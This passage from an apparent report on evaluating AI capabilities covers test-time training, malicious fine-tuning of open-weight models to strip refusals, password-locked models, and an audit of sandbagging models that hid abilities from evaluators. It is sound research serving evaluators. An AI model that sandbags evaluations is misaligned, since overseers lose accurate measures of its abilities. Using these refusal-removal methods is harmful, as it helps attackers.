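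The weight updates still matter because the updated model beat the human record of 1,371 microseconds, while the frozen model stayed well short of it even when it could build on earlier solutions. More sampling would probably not have closed the gap, since the frozen model's best score had stopped improving.

These are single runs on one problem, and the researchers matched the number of attempts, not the cost. Updating an adapter takes extra computation, so a frozen model could make somewhat more attempts for the same money. To measure how much of the gain comes from the weight updates and how much from access to earlier solutions, an evaluator should test the frozen model with and without that access, test the updated model with it, and repeat each run several times.

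### When updates make the model worse

Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, found that test-time training reduced performance. The experiment used the same gpt-oss-120b model, already trained on 80 similar tasks, and gave each method 320 attempts across five GPU kernel tasks. Before any test-time updates, 53.3% of attempts produced a correct kernel that ran faster than the baseline. After one to five updates, the best saved version of the model did so in 30.6% of attempts.

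The paper also compares the 30.6% with the frozen model's 90% success rate, but that comparison is unfair because a task counts toward the 90% if any of 64 attempts succeeds. The fall from 53.3% to 30.6% is the meaningful result.

Barnes blames a loss of diversity in the model's solutions. The updates made the model repeat mediocre solutions that had worked early on, although it had assigned the best ones a low probability. This fits the TTT-Discover experiment, in which 50 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning from scratch achieved almost nothing.

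Barnes suggests that TTT-Discover did better because its problems gave sparser rewards. That seems doubtful, because TTT-Discover also used continuous rewards and two of its problems were GPU kernels. Differences in the number of updates, the objective and the reuse of earlier solutions seem more likely explanations. Barnes's tasks also left little room for improvement, since the frozen model solved all five within 32 attempts. An evaluator can't conclude from a few updates on easy tasks that a longer run on a hard task would fail.

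Longer training runs can make a model worse. Chen and colleagues describe training on code in which the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from a genuine check. Evaluators should therefore save the model regularly during training and test the saved versions, and also keep the best solution from any step.

### Tasks that only pass or fail

All of TTT-Discover's problems give partial credit. For example, a slightly faster kernel scores slightly higher. Many cybersecurity exercises, however, report only success or failure. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are zero and the group provides no training signal for ordinary reinforcement learning. For a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, this would happen in about 94% of groups of 64 attempts.

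*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way for a model to learn before its first success. After a failed attempt, the model sees the error messages and reassesses each token it wrote. Training then makes the model behave more like it would if it had seen the error messages, even when it hasn't. The researchers tested this on programming problems with the small model Qwen3-8B, allowing up to 2,750 attempts per problem.

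| Method | Very hard problems (9) | Hard problems (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 41.5% | 72.3% |
| Feedback in the prompt | 35.6% | 68.4% |
| Weight updates from feedback | 53.2% | 78% |

On the very hard problems, the frozen model succeeded in fewer than one attempt in 2,000. Putting feedback in the prompt did worse than starting afresh, perhaps because the prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts and the model had to drop its oldest feedback, a limit that weight updates avoid.

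On the very hard problems, the advantage over independent attempts is only about one problem in nine. The updated model did, after 321 attempts, solve one problem that neither alternative solved. This shows that a model can learn from a pass-or-fail task if failures produce informative error messages. The method would not work on a target that returns nothing after a failed attempt.

### Updating the scaffold and the weights together

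SIA, the system from Hebbar and colleagues whose legal test leaked into training, lets one model decide when to rewrite another model's scaffold and when to update that model's weights. In all three tests, the first model rewrote the scaffold until progress stalled, then switched to updating the weights.

| Task | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold changes and weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel for protein-structure software, microseconds (lower is better) | 12,483 | 1,017 |
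| Identifying the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (higher is better) | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues don't report equal budgets for the two columns, and the weight updates were added to the scaffold work, so some of the gain may reflect additional attempts. The scaffold-only kernel also looks like a weak baseline. In TTT-Discover's tests on what appears to be the same problem, the same frozen model reached 5,390 microseconds through repeated sampling and 2,061 by building on earlier solutions.

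The improvement on the gene data came from two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative values. The scaffold search never found this step, but a biologist could have suggested it in a sentence. SIA shows that weight updates can restart a stalled search, but not that the frozen model had reached its limit.

### A small trained guide for a frozen model

The experiments so far require access to the weights of the model that does the work. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Evolving in Thought Space* by training a separate, smaller model. In their system, Guidance-TTT, a guide model with 8 or 14 billion weights proposes a change to an earlier solution, and a much stronger frozen model writes the code. The system uses the verifier's score to update only the guide. A run consists of 30 updates and 3,840 attempts.

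With the open-weight model GLM-5.2 writing the code, the system scored 91.89 on a shape-packing problem when its 8-billion-weight guide was trained and 84.85 when it was not. Training the guide reduced the protein-structure kernel's runtime only from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds. Each figure comes from a single search, so chance could explain the kernel result and perhaps part of the packing result.

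The method also cost less on the packing problem. Guiding a frozen gpt-oss-120b cost about $120 and scored 83.19, while updating that model directly with TTT-Discover cost about $283 and scored 83.72. The direct run made several times as many attempts, so only part of the saving comes from training a smaller model.

Guidance-TTT matters for closed models because the frozen model only has to answer requests. Someone with ordinary API access could train an open-weight guide to direct a closed flagship, then send the guide's proposals to it. Ordinary customers still can't change the flagship's weights, but the earlier advice to leave weight updates out of tests that simulate them needs an exception for training a guide.

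There is still little evidence that this works on closed models. Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the frozen model in one run and scored 85.32 on the packing problem. They didn't run GPT-5.4 with an untrained guide, so we can't tell whether training the guide helped. An evaluator could test this by comparing trained and untrained guides with the same closed model and the same number of requests. A real attacker would also have to get thousands of related requests past the provider's safeguards and monitoring, and a test without safeguards would not measure how hard that is.

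### Exploited verifiers and narrow searches

Training for thousands of attempts against one verifier encourages solutions that fit that verifier, including any flaws it fails to detect. The organisers of the kernel competition noted that TTT-Discover's winning kernel stores some numbers at reduced precision. The rules allow this, but it could cause numerical errors in full-scale use. Hebbar and colleagues warn that the risk may grow when a system optimises both scaffold and weights against the same verifier, although they didn't measure this.

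The remedy is to test the final solution on cases not used in training. Jiang and colleagues did this for programs that solve a statistical problem called the Lasso. Two programs from searches with GLM-5.2 passed all 15 new cases, while one from a search with gpt-oss-120b failed two. They also re-timed TTT-Discover's kernel with different software versions and got 1,262 microseconds instead of the published 1,161. This 9% difference is almost as large as SIA's claimed 12% lead over TTT-Discover, so evaluators should re-run competing solutions on the same machine before ranking them.

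Searches can also narrow too far. Guidance-TTT found its best packing program at update 27. The last three updates produced 341 valid programs, none better than that one, and every starting point in those updates descended from a single earlier solution. When a search plateaus like this, evaluators should restart it from different solutions, much as they would restart a looping agent.

### From harmless proxies to dangerous tasks

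None of these experiments measured a dangerous capability. The tasks were mathematics, programming, GPU kernels, packing, legal classification and cleaning gene-activity data. The gene-activity task involves biology but poses no obvious danger, and an expert reviewer warned that a better score on it might not bring new biological insight. The closest result on an offensive task comes from the Princeton study's self-training, which updated the weights before the test and has no proven benefit.

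Cybersecurity shares some of the features that helped in the proxies. It has quick checks and often provides informative error messages, and a long attack can earn partial credit for each step. The main difference is the length of an attempt. TTT-Discover's attempts averaged 19,000 tokens, while AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for a cybersecurity run and paid about $10 per run on average. At that price, 25,600 attempts would cost $256,000 and Guidance-TTT's 3,840 attempts would cost $38,400, before any training costs. The $36 attacker in the Princeton study could not afford either, but both are well within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI has simulated. Attempts at short subtasks with their own checks would cost far less.

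Laboratory biology is much less suited to these methods. If each result took a week and a laboratory could run 100 experiments at a time, 25,600 attempts would take almost five years. An attacker could replace the experiments with computer predictions, but the model would also learn to exploit the errors in those predictions. Learning from agreement needs no experiments, but the small gains on GPQA suggest it would add little for models whose answers are little better than guesses.

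*No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes how an agent can update its weights during an attempt when the target allows only one. The agent trains an adapter on its own messages or on what the environment returns, then uses the updated adapter in later steps. This requires neither a reward nor a retry, so evaluators shouldn't assume that single-attempt targets rule out test-time training.

Weight updates can also weaken a model's refusal training. *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails* reports that these updates consistently made attacks on refusals more successful. However, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found mixed effects and little change after training on mathematics alone.

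## Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous domain before testing it

An attacker who has a model's weights can fine-tune the model on a dangerous domain before choosing a target. The developer can do this first by fine-tuning a copy of the model on secured computers, measuring what the copy can do, and then deciding whether to release the original. Such tests matter most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights or see how people use them.

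OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. It combines anti-refusal training, which teaches the model to answer requests it would otherwise decline, with domain training, which makes it better at the subject. The two require very different budgets and skills, so evaluators should measure their effects separately.

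### Removing refusals

Refusal training is easy to undo. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They note that even if a model resists thousands of steps of such fine-tuning, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

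Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much capability refusals conceal. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

*D* = *a* × *c*,

where *a* is the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, and *c* is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the amount by which *D* rises when someone removes the safeguards. The researchers removed them from Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and from Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

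The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the stripped versions complied with up to 95%. Stripping barely changed accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The gap between the original and stripped versions therefore widened as the models grew, and the Qwen models followed the same pattern. Refusals kept *D* low in nearly all the originals, so someone testing only the released versions would have seen little sign that the larger models had more knowledge.

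If the smallest and largest Llama models both complied with 95% of requests, *D* would be 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. These figures understate the difference between the models, because random guessing would get a quarter of the four-option questions right. Corrected for guessing, accuracy is about 40% for the smallest model and about 80% for the largest.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that two model families are too few to establish a general rule, and that neither family had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. *D* is also a rough proxy because it combines accuracy on harmless questions with compliance on a separate set of dangerous ones. It will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones.

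Some methods of removing refusals also weaken the model more than others. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers typically lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, though by less in larger models. Refusal ablation, which edits the weights to erase an internal signal associated with refusing, lowered it hardly at all. The multiple-choice scores did not reveal this difference. An evaluator who uses a damaging method could test a weaker model than an attacker would build, so it is worth also checking the modified model on harmless open-ended questions.

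### OpenAI's simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a similar model from scratch.

That budget is a substantial fraction of the original training cost. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, which would cost less than $9.5 million at the Princeton study's rate of under $4.50 an hour. The simulated attacker was therefore limited more by expertise than by money.

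The researchers used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning and to answer specialist questions, including questions about laboratory protocols that another model had inserted errors into. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises at high school, college and unclassified levels, holding back the professional-level exercises for the final test. They blocked websites that contained solutions.

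OpenAI compared the tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much it would add to what attackers could already download. It also compared the tuned model with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of capability in both domains. This helped show whether a tuned gpt-oss might reach that level.

| Test | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Tuned gpt-oss compared with experts |
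|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | Lower | Above the approximate expert score of 20% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Below the 80th-percentile expert's 54% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Below the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4% |
| Professional capture-the-flag exercises | Three points lower | No human comparison |
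| Simulated network attacks | Both 0% without hints | No human comparison |

The tuned model's one win over o3 is doubtful. In the model card, which reports results for a slightly different version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge as well. SecureBio ran four more sets of biology questions, on which the tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. In SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual testing and longer design tasks, the tuned model was less reliable than o3.

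OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such evidence, concluded that the tuned model did not reach High in either domain. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored nearly as well as the tuned model, even without tuning. OpenAI then released the weights. Wallace and colleagues say that the results contributed to that decision, along with threat models and available safeguards.

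### What the training added

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to browse. The released model scored about zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, while the tuned model beat the experts. The tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, where refusals were not the problem, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

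In cybersecurity, the training produced only a slight gain on the professional exercises, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either, as the tuned model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases and found useful information online in only 4%. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. These weaknesses affect long tasks of any kind, and gpt-oss had already had extensive training on such tasks.

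The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on a stronger model's successful runs, and having it propose several next steps and choose the best. No method added more than four points.

Accuracy in biology stayed flat as majority voting used more sampled answers. This can happen even if the model's answers vary a lot. If the model gives the right answer to one question 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a large vote will nearly always pick the wrong one. On another question the percentages may be reversed, and the vote will nearly always be right. Voting makes the model more consistent on both questions but leaves its average accuracy almost unchanged.

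To estimate the effect of repeated attempts in cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues fitted the professional exercise results to

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*),

where *α* allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. If *α* were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of them. That figure is very uncertain, since the model card describes only 16 runs per exercise. Hundreds of attempts would in any case be realistic only against targets that allow retries.

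### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

OpenAI did not tune the rival open models, and on some tests it gave only gpt-oss a browser. The comparison therefore understates what an attacker could get from the rivals, which makes the risk added by gpt-oss look larger than it was. This bias favored caution in the release decision, but the comparison does not show how dangerous tuning could already make the rivals.

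The ranking also depends on the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later found that gpt-oss scored 42.2% on one cybersecurity benchmark, below Kimi K2 Thinking's 50.5%. On another benchmark, gpt-oss scored higher, with 49.5% to Kimi K2 Thinking's 40.0%.

Comparing a new model with existing ones has a deeper weakness when developers do it for every release. If each of ten releases raises the best open model's score by two points, each increase looks small, but together they add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. The absolute comparison was fairly close in biology. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in that domain, so o3 was not far below the High threshold.

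The test may also have missed some capability. The training sets were small, the scaffolds were simple, and the cybersecurity exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps, so a low score is only indirect evidence about what a person could do in a laboratory.

OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology material in the model's original training data. This seemed to make little difference, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might therefore gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology text. I give this limited weight, since a model may learn most of what a body of material contains from half of it. Casper and colleagues cite other studies in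 which more thorough filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, so restoring the missing material might matter more for those models.

The study's biggest limitation is probably its age. The researchers trained the model and then froze it, so they did not test the methods developed in 2026 for updating weights during a task. They also used gpt-oss, whose poor handling of long tasks limited what domain training could achieve. A model that handles long tasks well might gain more from specialist training, or might already have the specialist skill, and we can't tell which from the small gain for gpt-oss.

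### What developers and governments test in 2026

For closed models, developers usually remove refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic ran helpful-only versions of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 on some biology tests. Outside reviewers of the gpt-oss work saw results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, so OpenAI has also done domain training on a closed model.

Open-weight developers rarely publish tests of modified models. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5. Only the gpt-oss documents described tests after tampering, a term that covers fine-tuning and other changes to a model's weights or internal workings. Some developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

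The Chinese developer Z.AI now supports such testing in principle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI produced with the social enterprise Concordia AI, calls capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" before an open-weight release. It also describes how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners and then more widely, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. It does not specify whether those evaluations included fine-tuning.

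Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after its release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but CAISI had also published an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises Anthropic's results on a benchmark of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, where GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. For a model this capable, bypassing its refusals may be enough to create a serious risk, and domain training would increase that risk.

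Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that these figures come from a launch announcement, not a technical report.

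K3.1 Pro scored 81% as Moonshot released it, but an attacker could train it further, and the score doesn't show how quickly that could restore the missing 9.5 points. Maier believes that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in later training. If so, the base may have kept much of the relevant knowledge, and the reduction could be easy to reverse. Tse and colleagues report that models whose initial training contained no hazardous material resist malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers patched afterwards. Testers could measure how durable the reduction is by briefly training K3.1 Pro on the domain and recording its score as training progresses.

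Governments have also concentrated on testing without safeguards. Britain's AISI and the US CAISI examined the earlier Kimi K3 in July, before its weights were public, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the testers disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed American models used for comparison, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models succeeded on 20 on average. The tests compared the models as their developers trained them, so they don't show how much of this large difference an attacker could close by training Kimi K3 on such tasks.

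### Whether domain training should be standard

The argument for making this fine-tuning standard is strongest for open weights, because an attacker can do the same training after release. Tse and colleagues describe users ranging from ordinary people who never change a model's weights to groups with budgets like a developer's. They point out that a skilled group can remove the safeguards and publish the resulting model. A novice can then use that model without knowing how to fine-tune one. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, but that barrier no longer protects the public once a capable group shares its model.

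Hardware is a barrier too. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Just storing a model that size at two bytes per weight would take about 75 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, though compressed versions need fewer. This limits who can train the model but, again, not who can use a service that runs the tuned version.

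Tse and colleagues write that tampering tests give "tighter upper bounds" on what an attacker could extract. Strictly, the score after fine-tuning is still a lower bound, but the developer's team can act as what Redwood Research calls a bounding adversary, so that its results put an upper bound on what less skilled attackers could extract. Fine-tuning may also expose abilities that a model is concealing. Researchers study this possibility by planting hidden abilities in test models.

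The compute needed is a reasonable objection to requiring the full exercise for every release. Casper and colleagues consider exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive because each attack has many settings. Testing every combination of five options for each of four settings would take 625 training runs. There is also no agreed procedure, so if developers were required only to fine-tune, they could comply with a weak attempt.

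Some steps take far more effort than others. Removing refusals takes so little that a developer could do it for every open-weight model that might come near a danger threshold. The developer could then run a small amount of domain training, plot the test score as training proceeds, and read the curve in the same way as a budget sweep. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend matching the effort to the model, with the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it.

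Secrecy is harder to resolve. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and did not publish the tuned weights, which was sensible but leaves readers unable to judge how hard the team tried. OpenAI partly addressed this by showing non-public details to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. The changes included more training data on protocol errors and a new test whose questions were not available online. OpenAI declined to apply stronger scaffolding across all the tests because it expected little further gain. Such outside review can catch weak methods, but a reviewer who runs the training independently would provide better evidence.

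The tuned copy is a hazard because anyone who stole it would avoid the work of making it. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 65 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Developers can limit the danger by restricting access, deleting the copy after testing, and training on harmless related skills where these are adequate substitutes. They can also stop training as soon as the copy crosses the danger threshold, since further training would make it more dangerous without changing the decision.

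These risks seem worth taking for an open-weight model near a threshold. If the developer publishes the weights without this test, outsiders can create the same tuned model with no security, and the developer will learn what it can do only afterwards. The case is weaker for a closed flagship model, because ordinary customers can't train it and testing a helpful-only version covers most of what they could get by evading refusals. Domain training is still relevant if the weights could be stolen, but the developer has to weigh what it would learn against the danger of creating a more harmful model that could also be stolen.

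## Checking whether the methods find abilities known to be present

When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises, its score barely changed. Either the model had little untapped ability, or the training was poor at bringing it out. Every failed attempt at elicitation leaves both explanations possible, and more attempts on the same model can't fully settle the question because nobody knows the model's true ability. Evaluators can instead test the method on a model in which someone has deliberately hidden a known ability.

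Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the method finds such abilities 90% of the time when they exist, and never reports one that doesn't exist, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4%. If the method finds them only 40% of the time, the chance falls only to about 20%. The evaluator needs some estimate of the method's success rate to know how reassuring it is to find nothing.

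### Models with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Anyone with the password can measure the hidden ability directly. The researchers then tried to recover that ability without the password by fine-tuning the models.

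The experiments used models with about 7 billion weights and covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Explanations of code errors improved quickly but never reached the level that the password unlocked.

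The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's level but often left them far below their hidden ability, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company trained the model on examples from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with any model whose hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples.

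The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining code errors. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never found a correct solution, so training had few correct solutions to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more techniques in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), including prompts with worked examples, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers. They also built a locked model designed to be harder to unlock. Prompting recovered its hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so for code generation. A method that passes a check on multiple-choice questions may therefore fail on the longer tasks that matter most in cybersecurity.

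All these locks are artificial. The researchers added most of them by fine-tuning a finished model, and fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes that more fine-tuning can undo. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead trained very small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples. That is still a small number, but a naturally hidden ability could be harder to reach than one hidden by either kind of lock.

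### Why one example can be enough

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between revealing a skill and teaching one in terms of information. Suppose a model could answer a type of question by any of 1,024 rules and gives them equal probability. An example with an answer that only one of those rules would produce eliminates the other 1,023 and resolves log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty. A locked model has even less to learn, since it already has both ways of answering and mostly needs to learn which one to use.

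A single long answer can be enough to show the model how it should respond, because it contains a lot of evidence. The letter of the correct answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information on average, which probably explains why multiple-choice questions needed hundreds of examples.

A model that lacks the skill has to learn it from the examples. If a task requires 100 separate pieces of knowledge and each randomly chosen example supplies only one, the model needs about 519 examples on average to cover them all.

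Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model learns with

EDL = Σ *ℓ*ᵢ − *nL*.

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's prediction error on example *i*, in bits, just before it trains on that example, and *L* is the trained model's average error on new examples. If the error is 6 bits on the first of four examples and 1 bit on the other three, and stays at 1 bit on new ones, the model has absorbed 9 − 4 = 5 bits. If another model's error falls steadily from 6 bits to 1 over 1,000 examples, that model has absorbed about 2,500 bits. Both models start and finish with the same error, so their scores alone wouldn't distinguish them.

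Experiments fit this account. *Bits That Count* found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

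An evaluator can judge whether a model already had an ability by how quickly its score rises as it sees examples. A jump after a handful of examples suggests the ability was already there, in which case an attacker could also elicit it with little effort. A slow climb suggests the examples are teaching the model the ability, which requires more data and skill. But a model may also improve early on just because it has learned the expected answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

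### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Fine-tuning on another model's answers can clearly teach. Researchers still disagree about reinforcement learning, in which the model learns only from its own attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

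Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate rises from 10% to 45%, but with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

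Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in one set, and for 24 of the 25 the original model had produced at least one sound solution. They also found that training on a stronger model's answers, unlike reinforcement learning, let models solve new problems.

Other studies report similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved these problems in about 24% of single attempts, and it solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts. Most of the overall gain came from better formatting, although longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that starting a model's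 answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of what reinforcement learning adds.

There is also evidence that such training can take a model beyond its original abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can do this for reasoning. In TTT-Discover's kernel experiment, the updated model reached a kernel speed that the frozen model never approached.

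*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that both sides may be right about different problems. Training makes a model more reliable on problems it already sometimes solves, and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. This seems the most plausible reading, and it implies that results are hardest to predict on dangerous tasks that a model now narrowly fails.

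Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. With enough attempts, even random text would eventually include a correct solution, so saying that the original model could already do a task means little without a limit on attempts. If an attacker can make only five attempts and each works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 5%. If training raises the success rate per attempt to 30%, that chance rises to 83%, and for that attacker the ability might as well be new. Evaluators can report success at both one attempt and many, before and after training, without settling the dispute.

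### An audit with hidden underperformers

A model could also hide an ability by sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, tested whether evaluators could detect this. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

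The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. One of those was a small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing. The team expected more from a model of its apparent size, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

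Prompting was particularly misleading. The team looked for prompts that produced surprising improvements, but honest models sometimes improved just as much, even with apparently irrelevant prompts. One sandbagging model improved less than some honest ones.

In a second round of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. For each test, it trained them repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model. This fully restored the performance of the sandbagging model that the team had missed in the first round. The other sandbagging model underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, and the team ran out of time to try the method on those. When the researchers tried it later, that model's score rose by about 35 points, compared with 13 points when it was given the password.

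Honest models improved too, by 10 points in some cases, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Some of these gains may be selection effects, because the team kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test itself. In noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same moves, so a model could win every time by copying the winning game in the single example it had seen.

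Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removing it is often enough for capability evaluators, because they need the model's full score whether or not it scored low deliberately. They still have to make sure that the training example isn't just supplying the answers, as it did in noughts and crosses.

Training the models to stop refusing requests did not restore any hidden performance. The audit suggests that a helpful-only model can still underperform without refusing anything. This matters because developers often rely on helpful-only models in their tests. Redwood Research notes that developers find them convenient because one model can be used to test many capabilities, whereas fine-tuning has to target each dangerous task separately.

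Training on a different task was also unreliable. It restored the performance of the model that underperformed broadly, but did almost nothing for the one that underperformed only on hacking exercises. An evaluator who trains on harmless examples to avoid using dangerous ones could miss a dangerous ability if the model underperforms only on tasks that test it.

The audit covered few models, and both sandbagging models came from the same original model. They had also learned directly from training when to underperform. A model that chose to sandbag for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the training meant to restore its abilities, making them harder to recover.

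### Models that resist training

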